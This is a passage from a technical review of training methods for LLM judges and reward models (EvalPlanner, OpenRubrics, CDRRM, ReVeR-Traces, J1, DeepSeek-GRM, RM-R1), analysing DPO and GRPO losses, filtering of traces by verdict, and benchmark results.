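The filter also doesn't catch false labels. When a pair is mislabelled, it rejects good reasoning and keeps traces that agree with the false label. Suppose the judge correctly contradicts the label 90% of the time. If its attempts are independent, there is a 79% chance that at least one of 15 traces will agree with the label, and about a 99% chance with 40 traces.

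These are worst cases in that they treat all lucky traces as equally harmful. Sound arguments about a pair tend to resemble each other more than mistaken ones do, so the judge may mostly learn the sound pattern. The rise from 75.4 to 88.3 shows that a judge can improve a great deal on data filtered this way, but neither team reports checking how much of the accepted reasoning was valid.

### Plans from a teacher that knows the winner

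In newer datasets, a stronger model (the teacher) writes the plans, and a smaller model (the student) learns to imitate its texts. Most of these datasets use rubrics, and they start from existing collections of labelled answer pairs. They differ in what the teacher is shown before it writes.

*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the teacher model the instruction, the answers and the label. The teacher writes a rubric of criteria that explain why the better answer won. Each criterion is either a hard rule, which is an explicit requirement in the instruction, or a principle, which describes a more general quality. If the instruction asks for a description of a vivid character in fewer than two paragraphs, the length limit is a hard rule and sensory language is a principle. The same model then judges the pair with the rubric, which enters the dataset only if the verdict matches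 the label.

Some of the labels in OpenRubrics don't come from people. Two scalar reward models ranked the answers to the science and medical questions, and programs checked the answers to one set of formatting instructions. Liu, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may inherit the biases of these sources. If a source tends to favor longer answers, the teacher will generate plausible-sounding reasons for favoring length, and the filter will let them through.

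Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, objected that such rubrics are padded. Most rubrics in the OpenRubrics data had at least seven criteria, and randomly removing a few before training changed a judge's accuracy by at most 0.42 percentage points. In their method, the teacher examines each answer separately, supporting its findings with quoted passages, and then writes a short rubric to explain the difference between the answers. They trained their plan writer on 3,000 such examples, and increasing this to 12,000 helped little.

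CDRRM's rubrics, which are designed to separate two answers, improved judging. With the same 8-billion-parameter judge, the average score across three benchmarks was 76.4 for direct judging, 79.0 with rubrics written in one step, and 85.8 with CDRRM's rubrics. However, one printed example shows how closely the criteria can follow the answers. A user asks for an executive summary of a marketing company's website. The better answer is one short paragraph, and the worse is a long formatted report that breaks off mid-sentence. The rubric requires a summary that isn't cut off, and it forbids headings and bullet points. Nothing in the request suggests that an answer might break off, and many readers would accept bullet points in an executive summary.

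### Why the student cannot copy such plans

The OpenRubrics student must write its rubric from the instruction alone, without the answers that the teacher used. Imitation training rewards it for giving high probability to the teacher's text. Since the student can't tell which answers the teacher saw, the best it can do is to average over all the possibilities:

p(z | x) = Σ_(a,b) P(a, b | x) · T(z | x, a, b)

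As before, x is the instruction and z is a plan, but a is now the better answer and b the worse one. P is the probability of this pair given the instruction, and T is the probability that the teacher writes the plan when told which answer is better.

Suppose that for requests like the executive summary, the worse answer breaks off in 20% of training pairs and rambles in the other 80%, and the teacher always writes a criterion to match. A perfectly trained student will include the criterion about breaking off in 20% of its rubrics, whether or not the answers it judges are incomplete, because it has learned how often the teacher mentions that fault but cannot predict when the criterion will apply.

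Imitating the teacher's reasoning would do more damage. If the teacher writes that one answer stops in mid-sentence, a student that isn't shown the answers learns to describe things it hasn't seen. OpenRubrics limits the problem because its student copies only the criteria, and many hard rules can be worked out from the instruction.

CDRRM instead gives the student both answers, but the teacher also had a label showing which one won. The teacher could start from that label and justify it, whereas the student has to work out which answer is better, and the teacher's text contains no example of doing that.

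| Dataset | What the teacher or seed model reads before writing the plan | What the student reads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EvalPlanner, first round | Instruction | Instruction and both answers |
| OpenRubrics | Instruction, answers and label | Instruction |
| CDRRM | Instruction, answers and label | Instruction and both answers |
| ReVeR-Traces | Instruction | Instruction |

### Using the label only to select

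ReVeR-Traces, a dataset from October 2026, avoids the mismatch by giving the teacher only the information the student will have. Liu and Wang (2026) made it to train a judge called ReVeR, which they present in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*. The teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reads only the instruction and writes its reasoning and a rubric. It then scores the two answers in separate sessions, so it never compares them directly. A program checks the label only after both scores are final, and keeps the example if the answer labelled better scored higher.

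ReVeR-Traces thus uses the label only to select among finished texts, so the label cannot influence what they contain. Self-Taught Evaluators and EvalPlanner also withhold the label from the model that writes the traces. ReVeR-Traces differs mainly in using a stronger teacher and taking its labels from existing datasets, some of them made by people.

Of 41,388 pairs, 30,310 (73.2%) passed the test. Each passing pair gave one training example for the plan writer and two for the judge. Among the 11,078 rejected pairs, the teacher preferred the wrong answer in 74.2%, scored the answers equally in 19.5%, and gave invalid output in 6.3%. Liu and Wang sampled each pair only once, which keeps lucky guesses from accumulating over repeated attempts.

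Some accepted pairs must still be lucky guesses, and their share can be roughly estimated from the rejections. The teacher's verdict was the reverse of the label on about 8,200 pairs. If those were all random guesses, about as many others would have matched the label by chance, and 27% of the accepted pairs would be lucky guesses. The real share is probably lower, because some reversals will be consistent errors by the teacher and others will be mistakes in the labels.

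When the teacher's plan misses the point on which the answers differ, the pair will often end in a tie or a reversal and be excluded. The remaining pairs therefore tend to differ in ways that a reader could have anticipated from the instruction. Acceptance also varied by source, from 67.9% for HelpSteer3, which has human labels, to 83.1% for UltraFeedback, whose labels come from AI feedback. The teacher's judgements may resemble those of the models that labelled UltraFeedback, or the UltraFeedback pairs may just be easier to tell apart.

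## Training on correct and incorrect traces

EvalPlanner's training begins by imitating correct traces, as in Self-Taught Evaluators, and then moves on to pairs of correct and incorrect ones.

### Three stages

Saha and colleagues selected 5,000 of their 21,729 instructions for the first two stages, half from WildChat and half from MATH. They kept the rest for the last stage.

| Stage | Starting model | Training material | Writer of the traces |
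| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | Seed model | One correct trace for each of the 5,000 instructions | Seed model |
| First DPO round | Fine-tuned model | Pairs of correct and incorrect traces for the same 5,000 instructions | Seed model |
| Second DPO round | Model from the first DPO round | Pairs of correct and incorrect traces for about 17,000 new instructions | Model from the first DPO round |

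Fine-tuning teaches the model to write a plan, an execution and a verdict in that order, even though the judging prompt doesn't ask for this format. For each instruction, the team picks one trace at random from those with the correct verdict.

The first DPO round reuses the same instructions and adds the incorrect traces. The executions come in groups of four that share a plan and an answer order. Within each group, the team pairs every execution that reached the right verdict with every one that didn't, so both traces in a pair begin with the same plan. A group yields at most four pairs, when two executions are right and two are wrong. Five plans in two orders make ten groups, so one instruction can yield up to 40 pairs. The "5K" and "22K" preference pairs reported in the paper are pairs of answers, and the number of trace pairs can be much larger.

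For the second DPO round, the updated judge writes new traces for instructions it has not trained on. Saha and colleagues assumed that traces from the earlier, weaker model would be of lower quality.

Each model trained for at most 1,000 steps. The team saved a copy every 100 steps and chose among them by testing each one on 300 held-out examples, each in both orders.

### The DPO loss

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the one used here. For a single pair of traces it is:

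L = −log σ( β · [ log( π_θ(t⁺ | u) / π_ref(t⁺ | u) ) − log( π_θ(t⁻ | u) / π_ref(t⁻ | u) ) ] )

The symbols have these meanings:

- u is the judge's input, which contains the instruction and both answers in a particular order.
- t⁺ is the preferred trace, which ends in the right verdict, and t⁻ is the rejected trace, which ends in the wrong one.
- π_θ(t | u) is the probability that the model in training writes trace t when given u. The θ stands for the model's weights, which training adjusts.
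- π_ref(t | u) is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy that training leaves alone.
- β is a positive number that sets how strongly training holds the model to the reference. A larger β keeps it closer.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Training minimises the average of L over all pairs. At the start the model is usually identical to the reference, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If the preferred trace becomes three times as probable as under the reference and the rejected trace stays the same, then with β = 0.1 the number inside σ is 0.1 × log 3, or 0.11, and the loss falls to 0.640. The loss would fall by the same amount if only the rejected trace changed, becoming a third as probable. DPO therefore widens the gap between the two traces but doesn't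 necessarily make the correct one more probable.

The formula comes from an older, two-step procedure. Developers first trained a reward model on preferences, then used reinforcement learning to maximise its reward r, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues started from the known solution to this problem, in which the best model gives each text a probability proportional to π_ref(t | u) · exp(r / β). Solving for the reward gives:

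r(u, t) = β · log( π(t | u) / π_ref(t | u) ) + β · log Z(u)

Z(u) is a scaling constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is impractical to compute, but it depends only on the input, and the standard model of preferences uses only the difference between the two rewards, so Z(u) cancels. Developers can therefore train the language model directly on pairs without a separate reward model.

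Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the model that wrote the training texts as the reference or, if it isn't available, a model fine-tuned on the preferred texts. EvalPlanner's fine-tuning stage produces a suitable fine-tuned reference for the first DPO round, because the seed model wrote the first traces under separate planning and execution prompts that the judge never receives. In the second round, the starting model wrote the traces itself, so it matches their main recommendation.

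### Why the plan cancels

The term Z(u) drops out because it is the same for both texts. In EvalPlanner, the plan drops out for the same reason.

Let z be the shared plan, and let e⁺ and e⁻ be the two executions, each including its verdict. A language model writes from left to right, so the probability of a trace is the probability of its plan multiplied by the probability of the execution given that plan. In logarithms:

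log π(t⁺ | u) = log π(z | u) + log π(e⁺ | z, u)

log π(t⁻ | u) = log π(z | u) + log π(e⁻ | z, u)

The loss subtracts the rejected trace's terms from the preferred trace's terms. The plan contributes log( π_θ(z | u) / π_ref(z | u) ) to both, so its contribution disappears, whichever model serves as the reference. What remains is:

L = −log σ( β · [ log( π_θ(e⁺ | z, u) / π_ref(e⁺ | z, u) ) − log( π_θ(e⁻ | z, u) / π_ref(e⁻ | z, u) ) ] )

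This is the loss for a judge that receives the plan as part of its prompt and learns only how to execute it.

The earlier numbers also show that the loss does not depend on whether the judge now writes the shared plan more or less often. Suppose training has made the preferred execution 1.5 times as probable as before and the rejected one half as probable. If the plan has become twice as probable, the probabilities of the preferred and rejected traces have changed by factors of 3 and 1. If the plan has become half as probable, the factors are 0.75 and 0.25. The ratio between the factors is 3 in both cases, so the loss is 0.640 in both.

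In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) derived the general result while training models to extract structured records from text, a task in which right and wrong outputs often share a long opening. They showed that the training signals from all tokens before the first difference cancel exactly, so standard DPO does not directly train the model on shared tokens it is unsure about. In EvalPlanner's pairs, the shared tokens include the whole plan.

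Saha and colleagues say that DPO teaches the judge to contrast traces "that vary in both the plan and the execution", and that building pairs for every sampled plan lets it learn to write better plans. Plans do vary between pairs, but both traces in a pair share the same plan, and DPO learns only from the comparison within each pair. DPO therefore doesn't appear to train plans directly. This is an inference from the published formulas that Saha and colleagues don't state, and it would be wrong if their code also paired traces with different plans. They report no comparison of the judge's plans before and after DPO that could settle the matter.

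### Two plans for one problem

In the earlier problem about a triangle in a circle, the correct angle is 76 degrees. Answer A gives 76, while Answer B leaves out the right angle and gives 166. Suppose the judge samples two plans, each with a reference solution, and executes each plan four times with the answers in the same order.

| Plan | Reference solution | Verdicts | Pairs for DPO | Chance of supplying the fine-tuning example |
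| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound plan | 76 degrees | A, A, A, A | 0 | 80% |
| Faulty plan | 166 degrees | A, B, B, B | 3 | 20% |

The sound plan yields no pairs because it has no wrong execution to reject. All three pairs come from the faulty plan, and in each the preferred execution is the one that reached A despite the faulty reference solution. DPO therefore trains the judge to recover from this bad plan, perhaps by ignoring it, but does not directly train it to write the sound plan instead.

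If traces were paired across plans, the five correct and three incorrect traces would make 15 pairs. In 12 of them, the correct trace would have the sound plan and the incorrect trace would have the faulty one. The plan terms would not cancel in those 12 pairs, so training would directly favour the sound plan. Some later methods give plans their own reward.

A plan with k correct executions out of four yields k × (4 − k) pairs, which is 0, 3, 4, 3 and 0 as k goes from 0 to 4. The training data therefore comes mostly from plans that work about half the time. Plans that always or never work contribute no pairs.

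As the judge improves, it also produces fewer pairs of correct and incorrect traces. If each execution is independently right 80% of the time, 59% of groups contain both right and wrong verdicts, but at 95% only 19% do. Mislabelled answer pairs then make up a larger share of the data. If a good judge contradicts a false label 90% of the time, 34% of the groups for mislabelled pairs are still mixed, and in those groups DPO trains the judge to favour the trace that agrees with the false label.

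Saha and colleagues build preference pairs for both orders of the answers to make the judge consistent. This works only if the judge's position bias is partial. A judge that always picks the first answer gets every execution right when the better answer comes first and every execution wrong when it comes second. Each pair needs a correct and an incorrect execution from the same order, so this judge produces no pairs for DPO to train on.

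### How plans can still improve

Fine-tuning trains the plan directly, because the model learns to reproduce the whole trace. It also somewhat favours better plans. The team draws one trace at random from all the correct ones, so a plan's chance of being chosen is proportional to how many of its executions succeeded. In the triangle example, the sound plan is four times as likely to be chosen as the faulty one. But this effect is weak, because even a useless plan often succeeds by luck, and the judge goes through this stage only once, with 5,000 examples.

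DPO can also change plans indirectly, because the same weights produce both plans and executions. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) analyses this kind of side effect in a simplified language model, using two texts that are identical except for their last token. Training the model to prefer one last token over the other also shifts the probability of the shared opening. The longer the opening, the more likely the probabilities of both full texts are to rise or fall together.

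EvalPlanner's plans could shift in the same way. The shift might well improve them, since a judge that gets better at finding errors in other models' solutions may also make fewer errors in its own reference solutions. But nothing in the loss pushes plans towards higher quality. Choosing between saved copies by their accuracy on held-out examples gives some protection, because a copy whose plans had become bad enough to lower that accuracy would probably not be chosen.

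### Settings that would change the result

Some developers add a second term to DPO that directly raises the probability of the preferred text. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) gives the combined loss, which in the notation used here is:

L_combined = L − α · log π_θ(t⁺ | u)

The added term has weight α. The probability of the preferred trace includes the probability of its plan, and this term doesn't subtract the plan's probability, so the judge would learn to write that plan more often.

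This would train the model's plans without necessarily improving them. The added term would raise a plan's probability once for every pair of correct and incorrect traces that the plan yields. In the triangle example, it would raise the faulty plan's probability three times and never raise the sound plan's. In general, it would favour plans that work about half the time over plans that always work.

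The second version of the EvalPlanner paper includes a table of training settings, such as a learning rate of 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ for DPO, about an eighteenth of the rate for fine-tuning. The table lists neither β nor a weight for an added likelihood term. Saha and colleagues trained their models with fairseq2, a library from Meta. Its documentation page, *Preference Optimization*, lists DPO defaults of β = 0.1 and a weight of zero for the added term. If the team kept those defaults, the plan cancels exactly.

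The library's one other relevant option, also off by default, divides each text's log-probability by its length. With it on, the plan terms would no longer cancel when the two traces differ in length. The effect on a plan would then depend on whether the correct execution was longer or shorter than the incorrect one, which has little to do with the plan's quality.

### What each stage adds

Saha and colleagues measured the effect of the training stages on RewardBench. All of the judges below use Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as their seed model.

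| Judge | Training instructions | RewardBench accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seed model | None | 84.0 |
| Fine-tuned on verdicts only | 2,500 from MATH | 86.2 |
| Fine-tuned on full traces | 2,500 from MATH | 86.8 |
| Fine-tuned on full traces, then one DPO round | 2,500 from MATH | 90.5 |
| Fine-tuned, then one DPO round | 5,000 from both sources | 92.3 |
| Fine-tuned, then one DPO round | 22,000 from both sources | 92.5 |
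| Fine-tuned, then two DPO rounds | 5,000, then 17,000 new ones | 93.9 |

In the experiments with 2,500 instructions, most of the improvement comes from DPO. Fine-tuning on full traces adds 2.8 points to the seed model's score, and DPO adds another 3.7, several times the sampling error.

If the plan does cancel, this largest gain comes from a stage that compares only executions. The most likely explanation is that the judge became better at applying its plans to the answers, perhaps helped by indirect changes to the plans. Fine-tuning also uses only one trace per instruction, while DPO uses up to 40 pairs, so some of the 3.7 points may come from training on more text about the same problems.

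The second DPO round is also worthwhile. A judge trained on all 22,000 instructions in a single round scores only 0.2 points higher than one trained on 5,000. Splitting the 22,000 into two rounds, with new traces from the updated judge for the second, raises the score by 1.4 points over the single large round. This gain is probably real, since it is about twice the sampling error expected for a difference between two such scores, but repeating the training runs would make it more certain.

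Saha and colleagues attribute the two-round judge's gain to the fresh traces. This is plausible, because the updated judge's traces contain mistakes it still makes, while the seed model's traces contain many it no longer makes. But the two-round judge may also have trained for longer. Each model could train for up to 1,000 steps, so two rounds could take up to 2,000 steps after fine-tuning. Comparing it with a single large round with twice the steps would show how much of the gain comes from the new traces.

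### Sources of instructions and numbers of traces

The judges trained on MATH and on WildChat have different strengths, but both score about 90.5 overall on RewardBench. The overall score here is the plain average of the four category scores.

| Training instructions | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,500 from MATH | 98.6 | 79.8 | 90.1 | 93.4 |
| 2,500 from WildChat | 98.3 | 82.9 | 91.7 | 89.3 |

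The judge trained on both sets scored 92.3, which is 1.8 points higher. It had twice as many instructions, but the mixture probably mattered more than the quantity, because a later increase from 5,000 to 22,000 instructions in a single round barely improved the score. That comparison is imperfect because about four-fifths of the larger set came from WildChat, so the mixture changed along with the size.

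The MATH judge scored a surprising 90.1 on safety, compared with 82.8 for the seed model, even though it trained on no safety instructions. Much of what it learned evidently carries over to other subjects. It may have learned general habits, such as checking an answer against a standard before choosing, or just adapted to the judging format.

The experiment on the number of traces is harder to interpret. Doubling the executions per plan helped more than increasing the number of plans from three to five. More executions improved every category, while the reasoning score fell slightly with the extra plans, from 92.2 to 91.6.

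This seems to suggest that extra executions help more than extra plans, as one would expect if DPO trains only the executions. However, doubling the executions also adds far more pairs. Assuming that half the executions use each order, as in the full method, the number per order rises from two to four. Two executions can form only one pair, while four can form six, so the expected number of usable pairs rises sixfold. The extra plans increase it by only two-thirds. An experiment that held the number of pairs constant could separate the two effects.

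### The missing comparison

The judge trained on verdicts only is the main control in these experiments. Unlike the full judge, which scores 90.5 points, it writes no reasoning, has no separate plan, and was not trained with DPO. Any of these differences could explain the 4.3-point gap between their scores.

| What the judge writes | Fine-tuning only | Fine-tuning and DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict only | 86.2 | Not tested |
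| Reasoning without a separate plan | Not tested | Not tested |
| Plan, execution and verdict | 86.8 | 90.5 |

Measuring the value of separating the plan from its execution would require comparison with a judge that received the same DPO training on ordinary, unstructured reasoning. The paper includes no such judge. Its test of different plan types doesn't provide this comparison, because every judge in it wrote some kind of plan.

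The experiment would need few changes to the procedure. The seed model would write 40 ordinary judgements for each instruction, 20 in each order, and the verdict filter would sort them into correct and incorrect ones. The team would fine-tune the model on one correct judgement per instruction, then run DPO with the same number of pairs and steps as for the planning judge. If this judge also scored about 90.5, the gain would come from preference training on reasoning in general. A clearly lower score would be the first good evidence for the separation.

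A further variant could test whether plans themselves need training by pairing EvalPlanner's correct and incorrect traces across different plans, so that the plan terms no longer cancel. The rejected trace would then sometimes contain a sound plan whose execution happened to fail. Comparing plans by how often their executions succeed would reduce that problem, and the eight executions per plan that Saha and colleagues already sample would be enough for a rough estimate of the success rate.

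## Reinforcement learning with and without a prescribed plan

EvalPlanner's experiments don't include a judge that received the same training as the planning judge but reasons freely. The closest comparisons come from three teams that trained judges with reinforcement learning in the spring of 2025. Meta built J1, with four of EvalPlanner's five authors on the team. The Chinese company DeepSeek built DeepSeek-GRM, and a group led from the University of Illinois built RM-R1. All three teams used the same algorithm, and each tested the effect of prescribing less structure for the judge's reasoning.

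### Group relative policy optimisation

DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in 2024 to train a model on mathematics. To train a judge, developers take one instruction with its two answers and have the current judge write several traces. A program gives each trace a reward, typically 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. It then compares each trace with the rest of its group:

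A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here A_i is the advantage of trace i, r_i is its reward, G is the number of traces in the group, and std is the standard deviation. Training makes the tokens of a trace more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Older methods train a second model to predict the expected reward on each input, but GRPO uses the group's average reward instead.

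For example, in the triangle problem from the discussion of DPO, answer A is right, and the judge writes five traces, two with a sound plan and three with a faulty one.

| Plan in the trace | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | A | 1 | +0.82 |
| Sound | A | 1 | +0.82 |
| Faulty | A | 1 | +0.82 |
| Faulty | B | 0 | −1.22 |
| Faulty | B | 0 | −1.22 |

The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so a correct trace gets an advantage of 0.4 / 0.49 and an incorrect one gets −0.6 / 0.49. The advantage applies to the whole trace, including the plan. The sound plan's advantages add up to +1.63 and the faulty plan's to −1.63, so training favours the sound plan if the traces are about equally long. In EvalPlanner's DPO pairs, both traces share a plan, so its contribution cancels. GRPO trains the plan directly but crudely, because a good plan loses probability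 whenever its execution fails.

Rare outcomes get the largest advantages. If only one trace in five is correct, it gets +2 and the others get −0.5. If all five are correct or all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair. False labels are a problem here too, because a lone trace that matches a false label gets the maximum advantage.

GRPO handles lucky guesses better than the verdict filter does. Fine-tuning on filtered traces trains the judge to imitate every lucky guess. Under GRPO, if all the traces for a pair are guesses, their advantages average out to zero over many pairs. If some traces identify the real reason, the guesses are right less often than those traces, and training makes guessing less likely. But a bad argument that reliably reaches the right verdict gets the same reward as a sound one.

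Two restraints keep the judge from changing too fast. For each token, training maximises

min( ρ · A_i , clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i )

where ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the judge wrote the trace. The clip function holds ρ within the stated limits. With ε = 0.2, a token in a successful trace brings no further gain once it has become 20% more probable. As with DPO, developers can also penalise the judge for moving away from a reference model, with a weight of β.

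### J1's data and rewards

Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 on the 22,000 synthetic pairs that Saha and colleagues had used for EvalPlanner. They applied GRPO directly to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, without first training them on example traces. The judge generated five traces per input at a sampling temperature of 1.0. The 8B judge was most accurate on held-out data with β = 0.01, while for the 70B judge they set β to zero to encourage exploration.

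Each pair in a training batch appeared in both orders. Besides the basic reward for a correct verdict, the team tried a stricter consistency reward, which the judge earned only by choosing correctly in both orders. With the 8B model, the consistency reward raised position-consistent accuracy on PPE Correctness from 39.1 to 43.9. However, the published headline scores match those of the judges trained on both orders with the basic reward.

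The pointwise version of J1 learned from the same pairwise labels. The judge scored each pair's two answers in separate traces, from 0 to 10 with at most one decimal place, and received a reward of 1 if the better answer got the higher score. Nobody had to define what a score of 7 means, which makes the data easy to collect. But scores of 9.1 and 9.0 earn the same reward as 9 and 2, so the reward doesn't tie scores to an absolute standard of quality.

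Tied scores are the pointwise judge's main weakness. At 70B, it got 50.6% on PPE Preference using its most probable trace for each answer, against 66.3% for the pairwise judge. These figures apparently count ties as errors. Averaging 32 sampled scores for each answer raised the pointwise judge's accuracy to 65.1%. On PPE Correctness, averaging raised it from 65.0% to 74.8%, slightly above the pairwise judge's 73.7% with a majority vote over 32 verdicts. However, the pointwise method needs twice as many traces to judge a single pair.

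### J1 and EvalPlanner

When both are trained on the same pairs, J1 does much better than EvalPlanner at 8B parameters and slightly better at 70B. JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval use position-consistent accuracy.

| Benchmark | Untrained Llama 8B | EvalPlanner 8B | J1 8B | Untrained Llama 70B | EvalPlanner 70B | J1 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPE Preference | 56.4 | 55.5 | 60.3 | 65.9 | 65.6 | 66.3 |
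| PPE Correctness | 54.7 | 53.0 | 59.2 | 65.7 | 70.2 | 72.9 |
| RewardBench | 69.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| RM-Bench | 54.0 | 68.1 | 73.4 | 69.5 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| JudgeBench | 32.3 | 30.2 | 42.0 | 48.6 | 56.6 | 60.0 |
| FollowBenchEval | 30.2 | 45.3 | 48.3 | 52.2 | 65.4 | 69.3 |

At 8B, J1 leads on every benchmark, by nearly 12 points on JudgeBench. J1 training improved every score at that size, while EvalPlanner training improved some a great deal but left the PPE and JudgeBench scores slightly below the untrained model's.

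At 70B, only J1's 2.7-point lead on PPE Correctness is clearly larger than sampling error. EvalPlanner leads by 0.5 points on RewardBench because it scores higher on ordinary chat (97.7 against 96.1) and reasoning (96.1 against 94.9), while J1 is slightly better on harder chat and safety. Whitehouse and colleagues chose among their saved models by RewardBench accuracy, so J1's score on that benchmark is probably slightly inflated.

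J1 differs from EvalPlanner in both its training algorithm and its reasoning format, so these scores alone can't show which difference matters. J1's prompt test helps separate their effects.

### The prompt test

Whitehouse and colleagues trained a second 8B judge with the same data and rewards but a different prompt. The new prompt requires the judge to write an evaluation plan between one pair of tags, carry it out step by step between another, and then give a verdict. The plan may include a reference answer. The default prompt requires only reasoning between "think" tags, followed by a verdict.

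| Benchmark | Plan and execution | Thinking | Difference | Sampling error of the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPE Preference | 59.1 | 60.3 | −1.2 | 0.7 |
| PPE Correctness | 58.9 | 59.2 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| RewardBench | 85.8 | 85.7 | +0.1 | 1.0 |
| RM-Bench | 71.8 | 73.4 | −1.6 | 1.0 to 1.7 |
| JudgeBench | 44.3 | 42.0 | +2.3 | 3.7 |
| FollowBenchEval | 50.2 | 48.3 | +1.9 | 4.9 |

The last column is an estimate. A score of p on n independent pairs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p) / n). JudgeBench has 350 pairs and scores near 43%, so the standard error is 2.6 points for one score and about 1.4 times that, or 3.7 points, for the difference between two. FollowBenchEval has 205 pairs, which gives 3.5 points for one score and 4.9 for a difference. RM-Bench has a range because it uses each of its roughly 1,300 prompts several times.

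The planning judge gets 8 more pairs right on JudgeBench and 4 more on FollowBenchEval. The estimated standard errors are somewhat too large, because both judges saw the same pairs and probably found many of the same ones difficult. But even if the judges disagreed on only a fifth of the pairs, the standard errors would be about 2.4 and 3.1 points, and neither advantage could be distinguished from chance.

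Another experiment in the paper suggests how much results also vary between training runs. The team changed the reward for incorrect verdicts from 0 to −1. Under the standard GRPO formula, this has no effect, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives exactly the same advantages. Yet scores fell from 48.3 to 42.0 on FollowBenchEval and from 73.4 to 70.8 on RM-Bench, and rose from 42.0 to 44.9 on JudgeBench. Unless the code treated some traces differently, for example those with no readable verdict, these changes are variation between runs. All three are larger than the corresponding differences between the two prompts.

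On the larger benchmarks, then, the plan format is unlikely to add more than a point or two at this model size. The results on the two small benchmarks do not rule out a gain of several points. One of these is FollowBenchEval, where planning for multiple constraints should help most. The paper does not report the same test at 70B.

The test is also narrower than a comparison of planning with free reasoning, because both judges were instructed to produce most of what an evaluation plan contains. Whitehouse and colleagues describe J1 as learning to outline criteria, write reference answers, compare the two responses and re-evaluate their correctness. But the default prompt asks for criteria, a detailed comparison and, when helpful, a reference answer, so only the re-evaluation is unprompted. The difference was that one judge had to finish its plan before starting to judge. The near-tie suggests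 that this fixed order matters little, but it doesn't show whether criteria and reference answers matter.

Most of J1's advantage over EvalPlanner at 8B probably comes from its training method. J1's planning version writes a plan, an execution and a verdict, as EvalPlanner does, but it beats the 8B EvalPlanner on all six measures, by 14 points on JudgeBench and by 3 to 6 on the others.

### DeepSeek-GRM's principles

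DeepSeek-GRM writes principles for the case at hand, critiques the answers based on them, and then gives each answer a score from 1 to 10. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this pointwise scoring, although the judge normally reads all the answers together. It reads them before it writes its principles, so in EvalPlanner's notation its plans come from p(z | x, a, b).

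The team first checked whether principles help without any training. GPT-4o did no better with principles it wrote itself, scoring 75.9 with them and 76.1 without on RewardBench's harder chat category. It reached 77.8 when the team kept only principles that had led to correct scores. This filter used the labels of the test questions, so the gain overstates what a judge could achieve on new questions. Gemma-2-27B, a weaker model, improved from 59.1 to 64.0 with its own principles and to 68.0 with the filtered ones.

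The team first fine-tuned the model on traces that passed the verdict filter and dropped questions that the model always judged correctly. Some traces were generated with the label in the prompt, and their critiques sometimes contained shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. The team then trained the model with GRPO, using four traces per group and a reward of 1 if the best answer got the highest score and −1 otherwise. This required a fairly strong penalty (β = 0.08), because with a weaker one the judge tended to collapse on parts of the benchmarks.

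The table compares the finished 27B judge with a version that writes no principles and with an ordinary pairwise judge trained with the same fine-tuning and GRPO settings. RMB is a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness in 49 kinds of situations.

| Judge | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
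| Without principles | 82.0 | 62.8 | 58.2 | 67.1 | 67.5 |
| Ordinary pairwise judge | 83.4 | 64.2 | 58.8 | 64.8 | 67.8 |

Having the judge write principles first adds 2.4 points on average, and the difference is larger than sampling error on RewardBench and both parts of PPE. This is better evidence for writing criteria first than anything in the J1 experiments. But a judge that skips the principles presumably also writes less before it scores, so some of the gain may come from the extra text. An equally long critique with no separate principles would be a better control.

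Liu, Wang and colleagues expected voting to be more effective when different samples used different principles, since each set gives another perspective on the answers. There is little sign of that effect, because the version with principles led the version without them by 2.4 points with one sample and by 2.6 points with a vote over eight.

A correct reference answer helped far more than principles did. DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy on PPE Correctness rose from 59.8% to 91.6% when it was given the true solution. A judge's own reference answers will often be wrong on problems this hard, but the result shows how much a correct one could improve a plan.

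### RM-R1 and the choice between a rubric and a solution

In *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), the judge classifies the task as chat or reasoning before it plans. For a chat task, it writes a rubric with a weight for each criterion and justifies the choice. For a reasoning task, it solves the problem itself. In either case, it then evaluates the two answers, quoting or summarising them, and gives a verdict.

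For the main version, the team first fine-tuned the judge on about 8,700 traces from stronger models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the first drafts, and about a quarter of them reached the wrong verdict. OpenAI's o3 rewrote those drafts using the correct verdicts. The team then trained the judge with GRPO on 64,000 labelled pairs, with seven traces per group.

To measure the effect of the structure, Chen and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning directly on Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct with three prompts. The plainest prompt asks the judge to compare the answers, give its evaluation and choose. It mentions no criteria or reference answer, which makes it a better control than J1's default prompt.

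| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | RewardBench average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| GRPO, plain prompt | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
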